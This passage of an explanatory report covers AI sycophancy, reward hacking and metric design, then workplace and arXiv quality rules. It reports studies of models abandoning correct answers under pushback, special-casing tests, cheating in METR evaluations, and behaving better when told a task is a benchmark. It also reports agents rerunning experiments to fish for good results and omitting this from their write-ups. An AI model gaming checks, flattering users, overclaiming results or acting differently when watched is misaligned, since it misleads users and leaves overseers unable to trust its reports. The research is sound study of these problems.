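If ratings are the main source of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic when developers train it on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Of their three tests, one measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another measures how often it takes the user's side on matters of opinion, and the third measures habits such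 as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct advice.

| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Matches the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
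| Validates or avoids directness | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

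The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the preference stage. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50% on the opinion test. After SFT, Tülu 3 had 34.8 of its eventual 42 points above that level, or 83%. That is still most of the effect, so Yang and colleagues are right that preference training cannot be the only source. OLMo 3's opinion score rose another 11.7 points in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify.

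They also estimated how strongly each training dataset activated an internal pattern they had linked to sycophancy. SFT and preference data had similar averages, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because preference training teaches the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so its effect need not depend on how sycophantic the text is on average. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones.

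Preferences may also have influenced training before the comparison stage. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the SFT examples, and a small model that imitates them could pick up their sycophancy.

### Agreeing because of doubt

Researchers disagree about where sycophancy arises partly because of how they measure it. The usual measure is how often a model changes its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that this measure mixes how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with.

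They define the gap as ln(probability of the model's answer / probability of the suggested answer), and the push as the amount by which a claim shrinks the gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is larger than the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 1.25. Another gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.58. A claim with a push of 2 on both models changes only the first model's answer.

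Yao and colleagues measured this in 13 versions of open models, before and after the later stages of training. These stages made the gap about two to twenty times as large, so models changed their answers less often even though they gave the user's claim no less weight. A model that changes its answers less often also keeps its wrong answers when the user is right.

When the claim came with the question, even base models deferred to it, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly kept these rankings of sources. But when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up its answers more often than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers held equally firmly. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely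 held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

This behaviour was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. These results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose base models scored high when they faced an objection. Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so their scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the exchange and which malformed answers they discard.

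### What the preference stage can add

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large effect in OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues had studied. They challenged its correct answers in 11 different ways. The model abandoned those answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, from a much higher starting level. Their objections took four increasingly forceful forms, some with supporting arguments or citations, which may have persuaded the model even before preference training.

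OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In half of the pairs, a large AI model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave better answers but was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they kept the same text but swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the resulting model gave way 0.6% of the time.

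The preference data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the model did not learn the simple rule that agreement is good, which is the explanation Shapira and colleagues' theory would suggest. It seems to have learned the behaviour from many subtle differences between the writing of the large and small models that produced the answers. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic in its official preference stage, but more than twice as sycophantic when Blank and colleagues trained it on pairs from those two models.

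Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which answers developers compare. But AI models wrote the answers in these pairs, and either an AI judge or a fixed rule decided which was better. The large effect in OLMo 3 and the small one in Tülu 3 are thus weak evidence about how human ratings affect sycophancy.

Experiments on small open models have shown that a model can become sycophantic without human ratings, so ratings are not the only possible cause. These experiments cannot show how much ratings add to sycophancy in a commercial model, whose developer may use feedback from hundreds of millions of users, mix it with many other signals and keep the training method secret. Model size may matter less than the training method. Yao and colleagues found that single claims affected models with up to 72 billion parameters in much the same way as smaller ones, though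 most of their work covered models with 7 or 8 billion.

Human ratings can train a model to please people when raters cannot or do not check the facts, and OpenAI's account suggests this has happened in a widely used product. But dropping ratings would not remove the sycophancy that comes from the base model and from the examples the model is trained to imitate.

### How far the office comparison goes

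OpenAI made a mistake like that of a manager who relies on counts when it trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts. It chose a number over a judgement it found hard to quantify.

Throughput becomes a factor before training, when a contractor sets the number of minutes per rating. A rater with a 15-minute timer is in the same position as the worker who can send 48 unchecked reports a day, except that the rater's errors go into a measurement of the model or into its training.

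Workers and models behave this way for different reasons, however. The earlier theory of workers with several tasks depends on effort being tiring, but a model trained with RLHF can behave this way without saving effort. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, whatever the reason for the score. A model has a restraint like professional pride only if its earlier training or another part of the reward provides one.

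Developers can raise *β* to keep the model closer to where it started, and managers have no equivalent control over employees. Developers can also undo a mistake faster than a company can change its employees' habits. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the GPT-4o update went out, so the fault spread much further than one careless employee's could, but OpenAI restored the previous version in about 24 hours.

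## Do models learn to pass automatic checks without doing the work?

Developers can avoid some of the problems with human ratings by grading a model's work automatically. If a model writes a program, tests can run it and compare its output with the correct output, and flattery doesn't affect the result. But tests can miss faults, so a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the work.

### A leap-year bug

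Suppose a program has to decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. The program checks only for divisibility by 4, so it gets 1900 wrong. A model is asked to fix it. Four tests cover the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the model earns a reward of 1 if the program passes all four and 0 otherwise.

The model can earn the reward either by adding the missing rule about centuries or by adding a line that treats 1900 as a special case. Both programs pass, but the second will still be wrong about 2100.

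Training makes rewarded answers more common, and these two answers earn the same reward. Suppose the model initially fixes the fault in 20% of attempts, special-cases the test in 5% and fails in 75%. By the formula for the tilted policy, training removes the failures but leaves the ratio between the two passing answers unchanged. If it continues until every attempt passes, 80% of attempts will be real fixes and 20% special cases, so the model will game the test four times as often even though it has become much better at the problem.

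On a harder problem, the model might start with real fixes in only 1% of attempts and special cases in 5%. The same training would then produce 17% real fixes and 83% special cases. The pass rate is 100% on both problems, so the developer can't use it to detect the special cases. By this calculation, reward hacking should spread most on problems that the model can rarely solve properly. Real training can differ, for example if one kind of answer is easier to learn or if the developer penalises obvious special-casing.

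A program that passes its tests may fall short for quite different reasons, which the word "hacking" tends to blur.

| Behaviour | Example in the leap-year case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploitation of the check | The model's reasoning mentions the century rule, but it special-cases 1900 because that is enough to pass | Its recorded reasoning, or actions that serve only to raise the score |
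| Honest work that meets a narrow check | The model adds the rule but breaks a calendar page that no test covers | Further tests, or a reviewer who knows the project |
| Overclaiming | The model reports that it checked every year to 3000 when it ran only the four tests | Comparing the report with the record of what it ran |

Further tests can show that a program is bad without showing which of these happened. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that combined the features as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained between the visible and hidden pass rates, and it was larger for smaller models.

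They treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, because an agent that followed the specification could have passed both sets. But a programmer can build every feature in good faith and still make mistakes when combining them. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as deliberate gaming.

### How hard can a developer push a proxy?

The best-known measurements of this problem predate today's coding agents and use a reward model instead of tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) examined how true quality changes as a developer optimises harder for a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models for the smaller models' scores, and measured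 the "true" reward with the large model.

They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the average of ln(new probability / starting probability). That average is the same quantity developers penalise in RLHF. They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. These formulas fitted the results:

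true reward (best-of-*n*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

true reward (reinforcement learning) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-*n*, *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve can show how many drafts are too many. The table uses invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 and sets the starting model's average true reward to 0.

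| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from six captures most of the possible gain, but choosing from 24 million is no better than taking one at random, even though the winner's proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

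Noise in the proxy explains why true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy is true quality plus random error, and quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. That half still grows as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise cannot make true reward fall.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, it may give high scores to any long answer. Selecting for length helps until the answers are long enough, then produces padding. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, which fits this explanation because they should score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

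The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not solve the problem. In these experiments, it worked like stopping training early and did not raise the true reward at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work confirmed the rise and fall but not every detail of the formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they did not identify an explicit law for this effect.

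The 2022 experiments also had two limitations. They used a reward model in place of people, so they could not capture the mistakes people make when they judge answers. The language models were also too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects, with automatic tests used to determine whether a model's fix is correct. In March 2026, METR compared the test results with the judgements of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the problems. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

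Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with anyone's code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written PRs that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of fixes that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Together, these gaps imply that about 58% of the AI's fixes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the fixes that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half.

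The baseline is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from only 47 PRs. Its margin of error runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. But even a baseline of 55% would raise the adjusted merge rate to just over 40%, well below 58%.

Maintainers rejected some PRs because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, despite passing the tests. They rejected others for quality, because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more fixes that passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved the quality. A PR could be rejected for any of these reasons without the model deliberately gaming the tests. The tests did not check whether code was readable, so an honest attempt could pass them and still be rejected.

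METR also gave each agent only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the code after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The study therefore shows that a test score overstates how much work is ready to merge, but it doesn't show that agents are incapable of finishing that work.

The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones do better. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, an open-source library for terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls early AI fixes that patched symptoms and were not worth merging. He writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This is one maintainer's experience with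 one project, though he has no obvious reason to overstate the tools' progress.

Models that score well can still fall short of acceptable work, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

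Better models may also have less effect on merged work than you would expect from their scores. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code switched to an older model. Their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. This evidence is thin, and slow human review could produce the same result even if the better model wrote much better code.

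### When the test itself is wrong

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken. Teams of five software engineers reviewed them separately and found 249. Based on these reviews, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

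Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they rejected working programs. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done so by guessing an unstated requirement or by writing an incomplete fix that a weak test let through, neither of which would show that it could do the task as described.

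Errors in both directions can cancel out and leave the score looking accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct. If the tests reject 20% of the correct programs and accept 30% of the faulty ones, then 48 correct programs and 12 faulty ones pass. The score of 60% matches the true share of correct programs, but a fifth of the passing programs are faulty. A developer who trained a model on these results would reward 12 faulty programs and fail to reward 12 correct ones.

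OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, where it had also found serious flaws. OpenAI's findings do not make the test scores in METR's study more credible. When METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

Agents also write tests, and these can make a change look better verified than it is. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make open-source programs run faster. In most merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had made anything faster. Such tests may still help check that the program gives the right answers, but a manager who counted pull requests with tests would include many whose tests did not check the claimed speedup.

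### How often do current models cheat?

Models deliberately exploit tests often enough to disrupt the measurement of AI abilities. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that the problem is especially serious for agents, because they can run code and so have many ways to reach a high score. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

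METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes people) that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
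| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. An organisation that looked only at whether the automatic check passed would have used the one in the last row.

Some developers measure cheating with coding problems that have no honest solution, so any pass must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked the tests on such problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when told not to. Both rates were the lowest of any model compared. They don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

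More recent models take shortcuts less often in tests, but this may overstate how much they have improved. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks with a tempting shortcut, which Claude Opus 5.5 took about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

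This suggests that the low average partly reflects an ability to recognise traps. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary benchmark task, and peralice has the impression that it does this about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. METR had already warned that a sharp fall in misbehaviour among future models might mean they had learned to avoid detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because testers could catch it.

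These rates come from different tasks and instructions, so they cannot show whether cheating is rising or falling across the industry. They also depend on how well cheating is detected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current detection methods as underdeveloped and often reliant on AI judges that read an agent's reasoning afterwards.

### Reports that oversell the work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could do original research. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with a recent technique developed by humans that neither model had seen.

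GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. But both models reported inflated results after rerunning nearly identical experiments, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a useless technique's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

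In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods drew on.

The reruns raised the score (exploitation), and the omissions hid the reason from the reader (overclaiming). Owen and Bye do not think the write-ups were directly untrue, and they leave open how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The finding comes from a single research task, but the researchers still had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

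A model can also overclaim without gaming a check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The model also made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, even though it was more accurate overall. Both can happen if a model answers more questions instead of declining when it is unsure. A user who sees only the finished answers cannot tell which ones were guesses.

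Some disappointing results involve no misleading report. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, so they would have closed every item on a list of engineering tasks. But they made little progress on the research questions, and the original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. One recurring problem was the agents' poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing.

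### What does counting closed tasks invite?

A company that uses a finished model is not usually training it, so counting closed tasks will not by itself teach the model to cheat. But the company decides what counts as closing a task and which agent to keep using.

Counting closed tasks most directly encourages honest work that meets a narrow check. If a task closes when its tests pass, nobody gets credit for making the code readable or for noticing that it breaks something else. METR's results suggest that much of this work would need revision before a maintainer accepted it, even if no agent had cheated.

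Overclaiming becomes a bigger risk if the agent's own report closes the task, because a false report of success then counts as a completed task, while an explanation of why the work is unfinished does not. The employee who assigned the task may also have little reason to question a report that helps them meet a target.

Counting closed tasks can lead a company to choose an agent that deliberately exploits the checks. Suppose a company tries two agents on 100 tasks. The first completes 60 and reports that it could not finish the other 40. The second completes 55 and closes another 25 by satisfying the check without doing the work. The company sees 80 closed tasks against 60 and keeps the second agent, even though it completed fewer tasks.

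None of these studies compared agents under different ways of counting, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the 25 false closures would probably do the company more harm than 25 open tasks, because an open task stays on the list until somebody deals with it.

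## Which measures and rules protect quality?

### Dropping the target

A company that keeps the wrong agent because it counts closed tasks could stop counting them. Under the theory of workers with several tasks, a company should do this where quality is hard to measure, because people who get no bonus for volume have no financial reason to spend less time checking.

The best evidence comes from the medical-device company that halved its target of 200 AI queries a month and lost mostly repeated and off-task queries. But that target was for using a tool, and a firm that drops a target for finished work might lose useful work too.

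Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, began treating AI use as a standalone performance metric in 2025 and later dropped it. According to an August 2026 article from SHRM, employees had complained that the policy promoted AI for its own sake. Chief executive Luis von Ahn now says that doing the job well matters most and that the company won't force people to use AI where it can't help. The article doesn't report whether the work improved.

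Dropping a throughput target removes one reason to skip checks, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do them. In the earlier model of delegation, quality fell even without a throughput metric because the worker had less at stake than the employer.

### Pairing a count with what happens later

A manager can keep the count and add a second measure that gets worse when the work is bad, such as defects, the time recipients spend on rework, or whether anybody uses the result. Conaway advises software firms to pair DORA's standard delivery measures with the rate of code rework and the cost per accepted change, but his article doesn't test whether this improves quality. He gives the example of Starburst, a data platform company that ignores token counts and judges its AI tools by delivery measures and the time taken to resolve incidents.

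People can also game a pair of measures, such as PR count and revert rate. Suppose a developer merges 20 PRs a month and colleagues revert 2 of them, a rate of 10%. If the developer splits each of the 18 sound PRs in two, the total rises to 38 and the revert rate drops to 5.3%. Both measures improve although the work is the same. Counting reverts per month instead of per PR would prevent this, but the developer could still repair faults with small patches, which add to the PR count and never appear as reverts.

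Another problem is that faults can surface after the manager has worked out the developer's bonus. If half of them do, that half doesn't reduce the bonus. A later bonus would account for more faults, but by then other people may have changed the code, making it harder to tell who introduced each fault. The proposed correction for sycophancy in model training has a similar limit, since the model's developer can subtract reward only for the false agreement they detect.

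The choice of second measure also matters. Bichler and Gopal advise journals to monitor how much junk they endorse and whether genuine authors keep submitting. They warn against relying on the average quality of published papers, for the reason given earlier.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

Instead of waiting for faults to surface, a manager can check a random sample of items and penalise the errors. Take the worker who can send 48 unchecked reports a day, with 9.6 errors on average, or 12 checked ones with 0.24. The worker earns one credit per report. The manager audits a share *a* of the reports and deducts *F* credits for each error found. Checking pays better if

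12 − 0.24*aF* > 48 − 9.6*aF*

which means that *F* must be more than about 3.85/*a*.

| Share of reports audited | Smallest penalty that deters (credits) | In days of careful work | How often a careful worker pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 6.4 | Every 83 working days |
| 10% | 38 | 3.2 | Every 42 working days |
| 25% | 15 | 1.3 | Every 17 working days |
| 50% | 8 | 0.6 | Every 8 working days |

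At every audit rate, the careful worker loses about 8% of their credits on average. Auditing 10% of their reports at 30 minutes each would take 36 minutes a day. Rarer audits save the manager time but make the worker's losses depend more on luck, and few employers would take away six days' credit for one honest mistake. If auditors notice only half of the errors, every penalty in the table has to double.

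The manager could penalise workers for not checking a report rather than for errors in it. If an audit reveals whether anybody checked the report, a penalty above 0.75/*a* is enough. At a 10% audit rate, that is 7.5 credits, about a fifth of the penalty in the table, and workers who check never incur it. It is hard, though, to prove that somebody didn't check.

arXiv introduced a penalty of this kind in May 2026. It bans authors for a year, and sets conditions on their later submissions, if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Examples reported by the news site 404 Media include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes to a summary. This makes no claim that the rest of the paper is wrong, only that arXiv can no longer trust it.

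A ban that long can deter people even if arXiv seldom catches anyone. Suppose an author posts six papers a year, values them equally, and saves a tenth of the work on a paper by not checking it. The ban would block six papers, so skipping the check loses more than it saves, on average, if the chance of being caught is above 0.1/6, or about 1.7%. arXiv may not reach even that rate. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes research-integrity experts who supported the policy but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. An author could also run a program that removes invented references and still not check the results.

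Raising the stakes can also work in the delegation model. When the AI in that model succeeded 70% of the time, a worker with 14 units at stake gave it tasks that they did better by hand. With more than 20 units at stake, the same worker would do them by hand, and the employer would be better off. But Huang and colleagues show that changes to workers' incentives can help the employer up to a point and then do harm. A worker facing a severe enough penalty, for instance, might refuse the AI's help even where the effort saved would outweigh the harm from its extra errors.

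### Signatures and labels

A penalty has to fall on someone, and named sign-off makes one person responsible for a piece of work, whoever or whatever drafted it. It also gives the checking to the sender, which is most efficient because one check can save every reader from doing their own. But signing can become a formality. A person who signs 48 reports a day cannot have checked them all properly, so a signature is worth little unless somebody sometimes asks the signer what it was based on.

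Disclosure requires less of the sender, who only has to say that AI was involved. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model disclosure in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* for platforms such as YouTube, where creators earn more when viewers engage with their work. In the model, viewers value work less if it is labelled as AI-generated, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. The platform also penalises creators it catches.

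Suppose a video made with AI earns 10 without a label, 8 with one, and 3 if the platform catches the creator hiding AI use. If the platform detects a share *β* of hidden AI use, hiding it earns 10 − 7*β* on average. Creators will disclose only if *β* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

In the full model, the platform gains from a disclosure rule only when AI content is moderately valuable and AI saves a moderate amount of effort. If AI content is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from using AI and doesn't improve what viewers see. If AI content is very good, the label makes viewers undervalue good work, and creators use AI less than they should. Wu and colleagues therefore expect the best enforcement policy to move from strict deterrence to partial screening and then to deregulation as AI improves. Creators as a group lose from the rule even when the platform gains.

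These results hold only if viewers mark down AI work because of its origin, which a company's staff may not do. But the model shows a weakness that labels have in any setting. "Made with AI" applies equally to a report that somebody spent a day checking and one that nobody read. A note listing what the sender checked would be more useful to a reader, though a careless sender could make it up.

### Judging the contribution and ignoring the polish

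Reviewers could commit in advance to judge only what a paper contributes. Bichler and Gopal suggest review forms that put the contribution first and base the decision on it. Their theory implies that this commitment becomes more valuable as polish gets easier to produce. In the earlier example of an author dividing effort between substance and polish, removing all reward for polish raises effort on substance by 5% (from 1.92 to 2.02) when polish is hard to produce. The increase is 25% (from 1.67 to 2.08) once polish is a quarter as hard to produce.

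Ignoring polish makes the choice of papers somewhat less accurate, because polish can still be a sign of substance. Suppose a reviewer's reading of a paper's substance is half signal and half noise, and polish has a correlation of 0.5 with substance. If the reviewer makes the best use of both to pick one paper from 100, its expected substance is 1.90 standard deviations above the mean. If the reviewer ignores polish, the figure is 1.77, about 6% lower. If the correlation is only 0.1, the loss is less than 1%.

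Bichler and Gopal also warn that whether reviewers should reward or ignore polish depends on the hollow papers a journal receives. If those papers are more polished than genuine ones, reviewers who reward polish will endorse more of them. If they are less polished, ignoring polish makes them harder to spot.

It is unclear whether reviewers can ignore polish. In a 2024 experiment by Feld and colleagues, which Bichler and Gopal cite, economists rated language-edited versions of working papers more highly and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. Editing can make a contribution easier to understand, so some of that preference may be justified, and a rule that penalised clear writing would be a mistake.

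### arXiv's cap

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once. arXiv doesn't conduct peer review, but volunteer moderators check each paper before it appears. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit hard to identify. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what rate is reasonable now.

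Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that rejected papers count toward arXiv's two-paper quota because moderators have already spent time on them. The two papers can be in any category, and arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines or backlogs. A paper no longer counts if its authors delete it before arXiv announces it.

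The cap applies to the person who submits the paper, not to all its authors. Five colleagues who take turns can therefore submit ten papers a month between them. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way.

Despite its author cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had risen by an average of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign that the cap slowed growth. However, one month is a short test, and submissions might have grown faster without the cap.

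The cap may affect few people. Nee and colleagues found that 3.8% of authors with a mathematics paper on arXiv between January and August 2026 had at least five, and 0.49% had at least ten. A limit of two a month would have allowed each author to submit 16 over those eight months, and co-authors probably submitted some of their papers. Other fields may have more prolific authors, and a person with five papers could still hit the limit by finishing three in one month.

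Total submissions are also a poor test of the cap. If the cap removed 1,000 low-quality papers while other authors submitted 2,800 more, the total would rise by about as much as it did, and moderators might still have an easier job. Moderators' queue length and rejection rate would be better measures.

The cap delays honest prolific authors. Someone who finishes three good papers a month and submits them alone will have 12 waiting after a year, which is six months' worth of submissions. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time instead of on how much science people do. Avasthi argues that AI tools and laboratory automation let a researcher get from a question to a result in days. The objection has force because the cap treats careful fast authors the same as careless ones. But moderators' time is limited under any rule, and without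 a cap, authors with a single paper wait behind the flood of other submissions.

### Fees and quick rejections

A cap on submissions makes authors choose their best papers, whereas a fee makes them decide whether each paper is worth the money. Suppose reviewers have time for four papers. One author has papers worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, and another has papers worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. If each author can submit only two, reviewers get papers worth 25 in total. If a fee instead deters authors from submitting any paper worth 5 or less, the first author submits all four, worth 30 in total, and the second submits none.

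The fee does better because it lets an author with an unusually strong set of papers send them all. It does better only if willingness to pay reflects the quality of the paper. If the second author's university pays the fee and the first author cannot afford it, reviewers get four papers worth 11. In *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, Lawford (2026) derives the condition under which a quota brings in papers at least as good on average as a fee that creates the same amount of reviewing. Lawford also warns that a fee can shut some authors out entirely when everyone has many papers to send.

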